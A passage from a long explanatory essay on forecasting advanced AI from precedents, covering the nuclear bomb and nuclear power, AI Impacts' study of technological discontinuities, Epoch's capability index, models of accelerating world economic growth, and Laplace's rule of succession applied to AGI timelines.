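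The programme employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and Ord estimates that separating uranium-235 took about 60% of the budget. If Grace is right about the physics, a slower programme would have produced an equally abrupt improvement in a later year. The spending, and the war that justified it, would then explain the date of the bomb better than the size of the jump. Grace considers it at least partly a coincidence that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history.

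The fourth explanation is that physicists understood fission late. People normally start using a technology when it is barely worth the cost, and improve it from there. Nuclear weapons were already worth a vast effort when physicists first realised they were possible, so there was no earlier period of cheap, poor attempts. This seems to be the best explanation for why the bomb was a surprise, but not for the jump in explosive power. If physicists had understood fission in 1900, the first bomb would still have been far above the trend in explosive power, but forecasters would have had decades to see it coming.

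### Electricity too cheap to meter

A nuclear power station uses the same chain reaction as a bomb, but at a controlled rate, to boil water and drive a turbine. An experimental reactor in Idaho first generated electricity in 1951. In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that atomic energy could supply electricity to the parts of the world that lacked it. The following September Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant fission reactors or secret research on fusion. Many engineers at the time hoped only that nuclear power would compete with coal.

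In 1962 the AEC expected the United States to have about 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980 (one gigawatt is roughly one large reactor). The actual figure was slightly more than 50. Utilities began ordering reactors in large numbers in the mid-1960s, and by 1967 the AEC had raised its forecast for 1980 to around 150 gigawatts. By the early 1970s it expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000. In 2000 there were 104, with a combined capacity of just under 100 gigawatts. The International Atomic Energy Agency's world forecasts from 1974 were also roughly ten times too high.

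So the AEC's forecasts got worse as it gained experience, partly because the new orders were misleading. Manufacturers had sold several early plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, so utilities were responding to prices below the cost of construction. Forecasters who treated the orders as proof that nuclear power had become cheap were partly extrapolating from those below-cost prices.

### Why the reactors were never built

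Slower growth in electricity demand explains much of the error. American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, and at that rate it would have risen about sixfold between 1973 and 2000. Growth slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and by 2000 use had only about doubled. If the forecasters assumed the old growth rate would continue, that alone would make their forecasts about three times too high. Utilities also cancelled coal plants, so the slowdown did not affect only reactors.

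That still leaves another factor of about three. Nuclear stations supplied about a fifth of American electricity in 2000, whereas planners had expected more than half. The obvious reason is construction cost. Most of the price of nuclear electricity comes from building the station and paying interest until it opens, and only a small part from uranium. Between the late 1960s and the 1980s, the inflation-adjusted cost of building each unit of American capacity rose severalfold, and construction times roughly doubled to ten years or more.

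People disagree about who was to blame. The industry's defenders point to safety rules that changed during construction and forced builders to redo finished work. Critics reply that utilities moved to much larger designs before they had learned from the smaller ones, and that regulators were responding to real faults. Both could be true of the same station. Slow growth in demand made either problem worse, because utilities that didn't need the power yet had a reason to delay construction, and interest accumulated in the meantime. The decline began before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by then, and they never finished any they had ordered from 1974 to 1978.

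France shows that the American outcome was not inevitable. Its state-owned utility built a few standard designs in large batches, and by about 1990 reactors supplied roughly three quarters of the country's electricity. The physics was the same in both countries, but they differed in who ordered the reactors, how the buyers paid for them and what other fuels were available. A forecaster could not have learned any of these differences by studying the bomb.

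The high energy per unit of weight that made the atomic bomb such an abrupt advance was of little use to a power company. AI Impacts observes that nuclear fuel also holds enormously more energy than chemical fuel for its weight, but doubts that this amounts to a similar jump in cost-effectiveness. Weight matters a great deal when an aircraft has to carry a bomb, but much less for fuel used in a stationary power station, whose customers pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour.

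### What does "nuclear energy" predict?

Like nuclear power stations, nuclear weapons are a precedent for how a technology spreads. Their arrival was the most abrupt on record, but they still spread fairly slowly from one government to the next. Ord dates the first fission bombs to 1945 in the United States, 1949 in the Soviet Union, 1952 in Britain, 1960 in France and 1964 in China. The last four countries took up to 19 years to acquire a weapon they knew was possible, and the Soviet Union had detailed help from spies.

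Even the time it took to develop the bomb depends on the starting point. It took about twelve years from Szilard's idea, six and a half from the discovery of fission, and three from the large American commitment. Someone who uses the bomb to forecast AI has to decide which of these points AI has reached, and they can't learn that from the bomb's history.

Nuclear weapons and nuclear power also each involved a long, steady trend that broke. Extrapolating the power of explosives would have missed the bomb, and extrapolating the demand for electricity helped produce forecasts of reactors that nobody built. Nuclear energy therefore provides two precedents for advanced AI. The bomb is evidence that performance on one technical measure can jump by a factor of thousands when new physics makes that possible, and nuclear power is evidence that official forecasts of adoption can be ten times too high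 when they depend on costs and demand. A forecaster could accept both lessons and expect an AI system to far exceed all earlier ones on some test, while expecting far fewer firms to buy it than its makers predict.

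## How often has a technology jumped far ahead of its trend?

The atomic bomb put explosive power thousands of years ahead of its trend, but people remember it partly because it was so unusual. To find out how often other technologies have jumped, AI Impacts collected records of ship sizes, bridge spans, flight speeds and other measures, and checked each for discontinuities. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology.

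### Measuring a jump in years

For each new record, the researchers calculated how fast the measure had been improving until then. They treated past progress as linear (the same amount each year) or exponential (the same percentage each year) unless it was very clearly something else. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend.

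AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years ahead of the trend moderate and anything bigger large. The calculation can be misleading when there is little earlier data. Columbus crossed the Atlantic faster on his second voyage than on his first, which puts the second voyage 1,465 years ahead of the trend. It was probably faster because his crew had more experience and knew where they were going. To account for such cases, a researcher judged whether the earlier data formed a clear enough trend for the new record to be surprising, and called the jump "robust" if it did. Of the 88 jumps of more than ten years, 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also large.

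### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber, in about 16 hours. Until then passenger liners had been the fastest way across, and their record in 1909 was about 26 knots. AI Impacts puts the bomber's speed at 106 knots, 351 years ahead of the trend. The bomber was about 80 knots faster than the liners, so a lead of 351 years implies that liners had been gaining a little over a fifth of a knot a year.

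The speed record for Atlantic crossings jumped in 1919 because an aeroplane could finally fly the 1,600 miles or so, not because aeroplanes had suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and Grace estimates that this would have put it only about six years ahead of the liners if it could have crossed an ocean. But early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, so the record didn't reflect their gains in speed until 1919, when it reflected sixteen years of them at once. The general airspeed record had only one jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976, and that was in 1956.

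The first intercontinental missile made a similar jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it starts out extremely fast. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing requires roughly 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any aircraft then crossing it. She thinks someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this jump. Someone looking only at the record for crossing the Atlantic would have had no warning of either jump.

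### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts found ten events that caused large, robust jumps.

| Event | Measure | Approximate years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
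| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

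Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one of these events. Grace's article on the results gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end, but twelve is 32% of either number. Some events appear in more than one trend, so ten events could produce 14 jumps.

The average trend had about one large, robust jump every thousand years. This figure is uncertain because some of the records go back thousands of years with hardly any data. When AI Impacts pooled the years from every trend, the rate fell to about one jump every 5,000 years. But the jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

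Forecasting whether next year will bring a jump in AI requires the yearly rate. But the 14% is the better guide to whether AI will reach a particular level of ability through a jump or through small steps, because a single jump passes through many levels at once.

### Where the jumps happened

Jumps were much more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well it did its job, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, including those that weren't robust. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. AI Impacts had only three trends in overall value for money. It found no jumps in them, but they were hard to measure and it could easily have missed some.

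One reason may be that a builder can improve one feature a great deal by giving up others. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was around one mile. But the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city. That was enough for Germany, which wanted to frighten Parisians. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, until new owners bought it and used it to lay the second telegraph cable. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was faster than a ship only for messages shorter than about 1,400 words.

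Many famous inventions caused no clear jump. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell substantially around the time penicillin arrived, but the steepest fall came slightly before doctors could have used it widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are too poor to be sure.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that jumps are uncommon because most technologies combine many smaller inventions, and a version that lacks a few of them usually still works to some extent, so somebody can build a slightly worse version slightly earlier. It allows for exceptions when few people are working on the problem, so one team can get far ahead, or when the technology doesn't work at all until every part is in place. It sets aside the first exception for AI because companies have strong reasons to sell slightly worse AI as soon as they can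 build it. The remaining disagreement is over whether general intelligence has a threshold like the critical mass of a nuclear bomb.

Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. If this pattern is real, a jump is likely to be followed soon by more fast progress.

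Grace warns that this was a quick count, and part of the pattern probably comes from the method. When progress speeds up, AI Impacts starts a new trend only at the third data point. It compares the first two with the old, slower rate, so a sharp enough acceleration will almost automatically count as a jump. The faster progress can also end abruptly. Egyptian builders raised the height record from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

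### How far to trust the 32%

AI Impacts chose many of its trends because somebody suspected a jump. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions, some by offering a reward and others by searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. They say the results are at best an upper bound on how common jumps are in technology generally. On the other hand, they studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Still, the 32% is not an estimate of the chance that an ordinary trend contains a large jump.

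The result also depends on which curve is fitted to the past data. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest ships as a stand-in. If their size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early. But naval ships seem to have followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper until it reaches infinity at a definite date, here the late 1860s. On that curve the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years early, which is about the largest lead possible, because the curve reaches infinity about that many years after the ship.

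The hyperbola also removes every jump of more than ten years from the naval record. It may describe the past better than an exponential curve, but its prediction for the 1860s was absurd, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. AI Impacts didn't generally search for better-fitting curves, so some of its jumps may be smooth acceleration that a simpler curve couldn't fit. Requiring jumps to be robust reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the *Great Eastern* is still on the list. Grace expects more careful work would change the list of robust events by at most three entries.

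The study also leaves out cases where something appears for the first time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains that when a measure goes from zero to a positive number, the jump equals infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate. If AGI is all or nothing, its arrival would be such a jump, and the 32% base rate wouldn't apply. That rate is only useful for abilities on which AI already has a score.

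### A count that did not start with jumps

Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. He read a little about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the list.

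His standard was looser than AI Impacts'. For instance, he counted aviation as a big discontinuity because the Wright brothers progressed so quickly, even though airspeed rose fairly smoothly. He guessed that about a third of his 12 would pass the stricter test for large, robust jumps, leaving 4 in 50, or roughly 10% after rounding up. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already investigated eight of his technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. That is close to his guess, but eight cases are too few to confirm it.

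Among technologies that do jump, Sempere found that the first jump came after an average of 88 years, excluding printing and counting from 1750 at the earliest. He turned this into a chance of about 1% a year. Multiplying by his 10% gives 0.1% a year for a technology chosen at random, the same as AI Impacts' figure. He took the guess of a third from AI Impacts' results, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. His count is better evidence that large jumps are less common than 32%, though he thinks the strict test excludes real jumps with poor data.

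For AI he raised the 10% to about 30%, though he admitted he had no principled way to do this. One reason was that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), about ten times as many as the largest model four months earlier. Some readers objected that performance had improved with size just as earlier results predicted, so any jump was in spending. But AI Impacts' list includes jumps caused partly by a burst of investment, and these would be just as abrupt for everyone else.

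One of those readers then estimated what a secret Manhattan Project for AI could achieve. It would cost about $1 trillion, at a time when the largest AI projects cost around $100 million. Even spending ten thousand times as much would put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, because the computation used in the largest AI projects was already growing so fast.

### Has AI's measured progress contained a jump?

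AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in the two AI trends it studied. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling pictures, was only a few years ahead of earlier entries, but the contest had just two years of earlier results. The best chess programs improved so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out on the graph. Both records end before the current generation of language models.

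The best available record for those models is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale built from nearly 40 tests (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Epoch's 90% ranges put the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and its start between March 2023 and August 2024.

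Epoch AI compared the fit of one straight line with that of two, but did not test whether a smooth exponential would fit just as well. Its *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more gradual than a single break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* later tried several curves on four measures and found that progress had sped up on three, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 show progress of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others.

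Progress can speed up without any single model jumping ahead of the trend, but Epoch's scores can be used to check for such a jump. The largest step between one record score and the next was 6.6 points, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, twelve weeks later. The best score rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that rate, o1-mini was about two years ahead of the trend. If the earlier trend was actually 6 points a year, o1-mini was less than one year ahead. As of 1 September 2026, no step had come close to the ten years that AI Impacts' definition of a discontinuity requires, so the index contains no discontinuities.

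But the test is almost impossible to fail. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump would have to exceed 140 points, and the entire rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, which set the record in June 2026, was 36 points. A standard designed for bridges and ships is too coarse for data that cover about three years. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI will advance abruptly should probably measure jumps in months of progress.

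The size of a step also depends on how Epoch builds the scale. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 is not really the same amount of intelligence as the gap between 115 and 130. Rescaling the index could make o1-mini's step look larger or smaller. Combining many tests probably hides some jumps too, since a model can suddenly become good at one kind of task while its average score rises only a little.

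One reader of Sempere's post thought such problems made the distinction almost useless. With enough archives and hindsight, somebody can nearly always find a measure that rose smoothly, even if hardly anyone was watching it at the time. He suggested asking whether a change was sudden for other groups that had to respond to it, as large European ships might have been for Tokugawa Japan. That may be the more important question for a government, but it is much harder to turn into a base rate because the answer depends on who was paying attention.

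The land speed record may be the closest match in AI Impacts' collection on the measure that Epoch does have. The record had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year, and the rate went up to 164 around the time the first jet-propelled cars appeared. No single car was more than ten years ahead of the trend over the record's whole history, because the new records came so close together. When AI Impacts split the history into shorter trends, it found four jumps of between 12 and 25 years.

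## What can two or three changes in world economic growth show?

By rough estimates, the world economy took more than 200,000 years to double when everyone lived by hunting and gathering, about 900 years once most people farmed, and 19 years at the start of this century. Growth became many times faster after the farming revolution and again after the Industrial Revolution. Many people who expect AI to transform the economy argue from this record that machines that do human work could cause a third such increase.

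### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson worked out what a third change would look like if it resembled the first two. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised through 2000) describes economic history as a series of "growth modes". In each mode, the economy doubles at a regular interval until a faster mode takes over. Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of world product (the value of everything people produce) covering two million years.

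| Mode | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | not comparable | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | over 9.2 so far |

Hanson's 6.3-year doubling time for industry is shorter than the roughly 15 years the economy was taking to double when he wrote, because his formula lets a new mode phase in gradually. He estimated that industry would not outweigh the older mode until 2020.

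He then assumed that the next mode would be faster than industry by about the same factor as in earlier changes, which gives a doubling time of one to two and a half weeks. To estimate the date, he compared how many times the economy had doubled in each mode. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived by 1996 at the latest. Other versions of the calculation gave dates as late as 2162. The December revision, Hanson (2000), claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days within the next century.

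The growth record doesn't identify AI as the cause. Hanson used an ordinary economic argument for that in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). An invention that improves one small sector can't speed up the whole economy much. But about two thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect nearly everything. Firms could also build machine workers much faster than parents and schools can raise and educate people.

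Hanson's forecast depends heavily on which curve he chose. A simpler model, which adds four exponential curves together, fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. It did better when Hanson used only the data up to 1900 to predict growth over the next century. The simpler model predicted 35-fold growth and his preferred one 22-fold, and the economy actually grew 37-fold. But under the simpler model, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years.

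### What two cases imply about a third

The forecast of one to two and a half weeks looks precise because the two speed-ups happen to be similar. A standard calculation shows how little two similar numbers can establish. Suppose each speed-up is an independent draw from the same normal distribution (the bell curve), measured on a log scale so that it counts doublings of speed. The forecaster doesn't know the average or the spread of the distribution and has to estimate both from the cases. A 95% prediction interval is a range built by a method that would catch the next draw 95% of the time. For n cases it is:

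average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the sample standard deviation, a measure of how far apart the cases are. The multiplier t allows for the uncertainty in estimating s from so few cases. With a very large sample t would be 1.96, but with two cases it is 12.7. The square root of 1.5 is about 1.22, so the interval extends 15.6 sample standard deviations on either side of the average.

Hanson's speed-ups of 246 and 144 times equal 7.95 and 7.17 doublings. Their average is 7.56 and their standard deviation is 0.55, so the interval runs from about −0.9 to 16.1 doublings. The next growth mode could therefore be anywhere from about half as fast as the present one to 68,000 times as fast. The present doubling time is 6.3 years, so the next would be between 12 years and 49 minutes. Just rounding the inputs to 7.9 and 7.2, as Hanson's table does, changes that range to between 7 years and 85 minutes.

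In his 2008 article, Hanson used the actual doubling time of about 15 years, which makes the industrial speed-up only 60 times and the farming one about 250. Because these are less alike, the interval becomes absurdly wide, from half a second to about 800,000 years.

A third case would narrow the interval a great deal, to 5.0 standard deviations either side. Hanson suggested the growth of animal brains. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years before humans appeared, so the hunting economy grew about 150 times faster than brains had. Adding this ratio to the 246 and the 144 narrows the next doubling time to between three days and eight weeks. But Hanson admits that brain size is not directly comparable with world product. The precision of the forecast therefore depends mostly on a judgment about whether the evolution of animal brains belongs in the same reference class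 as the Industrial Revolution.

Even the wide interval understates the uncertainty, because it is based on the assumptions that another change will occur and that it will come from the same distribution as the others.

### One curve instead of three modes

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate modes with a single curve on which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. In its equation, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power, B. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If B is above zero, output follows a hyperbola, or something close to one, and reaches infinity at a definite date.

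Roodman put B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC, in a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a critique of this kind of modelling. With that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, so if it followed the curve exactly, the next doublings would take 13 years, then 9, then 6. Infinitely many such doublings would take only 41 years in total, so output would become infinite around 2060.

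Roodman's own estimate is a little earlier because he fitted the curve to the whole record. He also added random shocks to represent events like the Black Death, and ran thousands of simulated histories. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. This range reflects the uncertainty in estimating the median from the data. It doesn't include how much shocks could shift the actual date, or the possibility that the curve is the wrong shape.

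He doesn't believe output will become infinite. He thinks that when a model fits the past well but predicts something impossible, it is a sign that something the model leaves out will become important. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the model predicted a collapse instead of an explosion.

### From output to people to ideas

The case for the curve doesn't rest only on its fit to the data, because economists also have an explanation for why growth would accelerate. For most of history, more output fed more people. More people had more ideas, such as better ways to grow wheat, and those ideas raised output again. Ideas have an unusually large effect in this loop because any number of people can use the same one at once, whereas two farmers can't both plough with the same ox at the same time.

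Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double the first three, which doubles output. If it also doubles its technology, the same inputs produce twice as much, so output rises to four. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so over the next generation it adds four units to each of the four, taking them from two to six. Because all four triple, output rises ninefold to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

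Higher output no longer leads to faster population growth, because people started having fewer children as they became richer. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended the historical curve for population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The essay *1960* (2019) observes that an ancient Egyptian or Roman economist with modern methods would also have predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century, so the trend had lasted a very long time before it ended.

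Output growth has slowed less than population growth, but both growth models now overpredict it. Roodman found that growth since 1990 was slower than his curve predicted from earlier data, whereas growth in the nineteenth century was much faster than predicted. Hanson's published values imply that the world economy should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. The slowdown could be a pause, and Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Still, a curve that was wrong about growth in both periods isn't a reliable way to predict dates.

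In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asks whether AI could restore the feedback loop. He defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years. If AI systems can do nearly all the work that people do, the workforce can grow without more births. The economy can turn output into more machine workers, which produce more output, and some of them can do research. Davidson also argues that even someone who distrusts every detailed theory of growth should give some probability to growth speeding up a lot again, because it has done so before. He concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible.

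Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that a small difference in returns to capital can switch such models between slowing and explosive growth. Once AI replaces labour, output depends only on capital, which now includes the AI. If doubling capital yields slightly less than double the output, diminishing returns eventually slow growth, but if it yields slightly more, growth accelerates without limit. The paper describes the mathematics fairly, but explosive growth requires only a value above the threshold, not one exact value. Roodman found that improving technology can keep an economy above the threshold even when new ideas become harder to find, because the economy has more to spend on finding them. The history of farming and industry can't show whether AI will replace enough labour to start this process.

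### How good are the ancient figures?

Ben Garfinkel examined the data behind these curves and found very little support for a long hyperbolic trend. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well.

Garfinkel's main complaint is that the early figures are mostly guesses. The economist Michael Kremer published the best-known version of the hyperbolic argument in 1993. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. The output figures are no more reliable, because economists calculate them from population. Roodman's series starts with four million people living on $400 a year each. He quotes the compilers of a widely used population atlas, who jokingly admitted that they sometimes "pulled numbers out of the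 sky."

Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population before 1700 and got a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5. The data are therefore consistent with anything from no acceleration before industrialization (B = 0) to a good deal of it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses one of the standard series and finds that growth rates rose roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which would put B near 1.

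Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel and conceded much of the point about data. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the ten thousand years before that. Nobody believes this, so growth must have sped up at some stage. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, which is quite believable, so this evidence for acceleration depends on one doubtful estimate.

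Christiano still prefers smooth acceleration, because it needs fewer assumptions than three separate modes and fits the data since 1500, which are better than the earlier data. Garfinkel answers that the data since 1500 are also poor, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World a one-time boost. He also doubts that one equation can cover foragers, farmers and factory workers, whose economies grew in different ways. He is right that an equation's simplicity is weak evidence when the process it describes is so varied, but he doesn't claim that his alternative is much more likely than smooth acceleration.

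The dispute matters less for AI than it first appears to. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that all the growth revolutions are in the past, but he points out that a history of sudden steps is no better reason to expect a calm future than a history of growth along a smooth curve. Garfinkel partly agrees. He says that if growth has jumped twice, a simple outside view gives a better than even chance of at least one more jump. But that estimate covers all future time, so it could be right even if no jump comes for a thousand years.

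### Faster than the last one, but still slow

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, argued in 2024 that each past transition was faster than the one before but still slow. Farming took millennia to replace hunting, and the industrial transition took centuries. If the next transition is faster by a similar factor, it might still take decades.

Hanson starts from the same facts but expects a much faster transition. He finds that both past transitions took less time than the economy they replaced took to double. By that measure, the next transition should take less than about 15 years, the current economy's doubling time. Hanson's *Testing My Growth Model* predicts a change within five years to an economy that doubles every month or faster. Two past transitions are too few to establish whether to measure their length in calendar years or in doublings.

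Part of the disagreement is about when a transition starts. Christiano describes an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the whole, it adds about five percentage points a year to total growth, and a year or two later it adds ten. Someone watching only total growth would see a sudden change, even though the automated part had been growing for years. Farming populations also grew for several millennia before the date Hanson gives for their takeover. Crawford's long transitions include these early stages, which Hanson's five years mostly leave out. Factory electrification was also slow if its early stages are counted, since four decades passed between the first power stations and the surge in productivity.

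### Who has to prove what?

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He expected many people to find this too wild to accept without extraordinary evidence. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he used the growth record for the more modest purpose of trying to work out how much evidence they could fairly demand.

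An economic form of the objection is that transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year, and the world economy, which has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, doesn't change that fast. Karnofsky replies that two centuries is a short and very unusual sample. Growth has mostly accelerated over the whole record, so the recent steady growth may be a "blip". He adds that the economy can't keep growing at its present rate for more than another 8,000 years or so. He argues that because the present is already so unusual, a forecast of another great change needs less evidence than it would in a normal period.

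Some of his evidence is weaker than it sounds. He notes that the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, but this would be true of any economy that had doubled a few times. Under steady exponential growth, each doubling adds as much as everything before it, so a Roman could have said the same of the previous 900 years. The present is unusual because the economy doubles so quickly.

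The argument works against anyone who treats 3% growth as a law of nature. It also survives most of Garfinkel's criticism, because even a history of separate growth modes contains large changes. Karnofsky writes in *A note on historical economic growth* that his case would be somewhat weaker on that reading but would still hold. He uses Roodman's projection to answer the objection, not as his main forecast, and he grants that the lack of any acceleration today makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

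How far the argument lowers the burden of proof depends on whether time is counted in centuries or in doublings of world product, the same choice that divides Crawford and Hanson. There have been two great changes in the roughly 100 centuries since farming began, a base rate of about 2% a century. Hanson's three modes contain about 26 doublings, or one change for every 13. If each doubling takes 19 years, a century holds about five, and the chance of another change in that time is roughly a third. Christiano favours counting in doublings because he thinks growth speeds up on a timescale set roughly by its current rate. Hanson's paper suggests a possible reason, that a larger economy may get more chances to discover a new way of growing. Karnofsky's estimate of two thirds by 2100 needs only moderately strong evidence about AI itself if doublings are the right unit, but a great deal more if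 centuries are the better guide.

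## Can a probability be worked out for something that has never happened?

AGI has no past cases to count, whereas the growth record contains two great changes. Laplace's solution to the sunrise problem gives even an event like this a probability above zero. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day. Before the first day, he treated every value as equally likely, so a chance between 0% and 1% is as probable as one between 50% and 51%. Each sunrise makes the higher values more likely. After n sunrises in a row, the probability of another one tomorrow is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three sunrises in three days therefore give 80%, whereas dividing sunrises by days gives 100%.

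This is the rule of succession. It gives the same answer as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and then dividing the number of sunrises by the number of days. The imaginary days change the answer a lot after three real days, but hardly at all after three thousand.

In 2021 Davidson applied the rule to AGI, treating each calendar year as an attempt to build it. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth in 1956, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 attempts, all failures. Adding the two imaginary attempts makes one success in 66, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66 and the chance of another failure was 65/66. The chance of failing every year until the end of 2036 is:

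65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

The numbers in between cancel out, leaving about an 80% chance of no AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance of AGI by then. He chose that year partly to compare his figure with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years.

### Even odds in the first year

The 20% depends on a starting assumption that hardly anyone would defend. Assuming that one of the two imaginary attempts succeeded implies a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, but Laplace's rule doesn't account for this. It lowers the estimate only as failures accumulate, so even after 64 failures the estimate is still too high.

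The early predictions also depend on how the forecaster divides up time. If each attempt lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83%, and if each lasts a month, it is 99%. The first attempt always gets a 50% chance, so dividing the same decade into more attempts makes success look more likely. By 2020 the length of an attempt hardly matters. Monthly attempts still give a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, and this consistency makes the figure look more reliable than it is.

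People reason similarly when they say that something that has lasted ten years will probably last about another ten. Davidson's counterexample is a building that has stood for a month. Nobody expects it to come down next month, because most buildings last much longer.

### Davidson's repair

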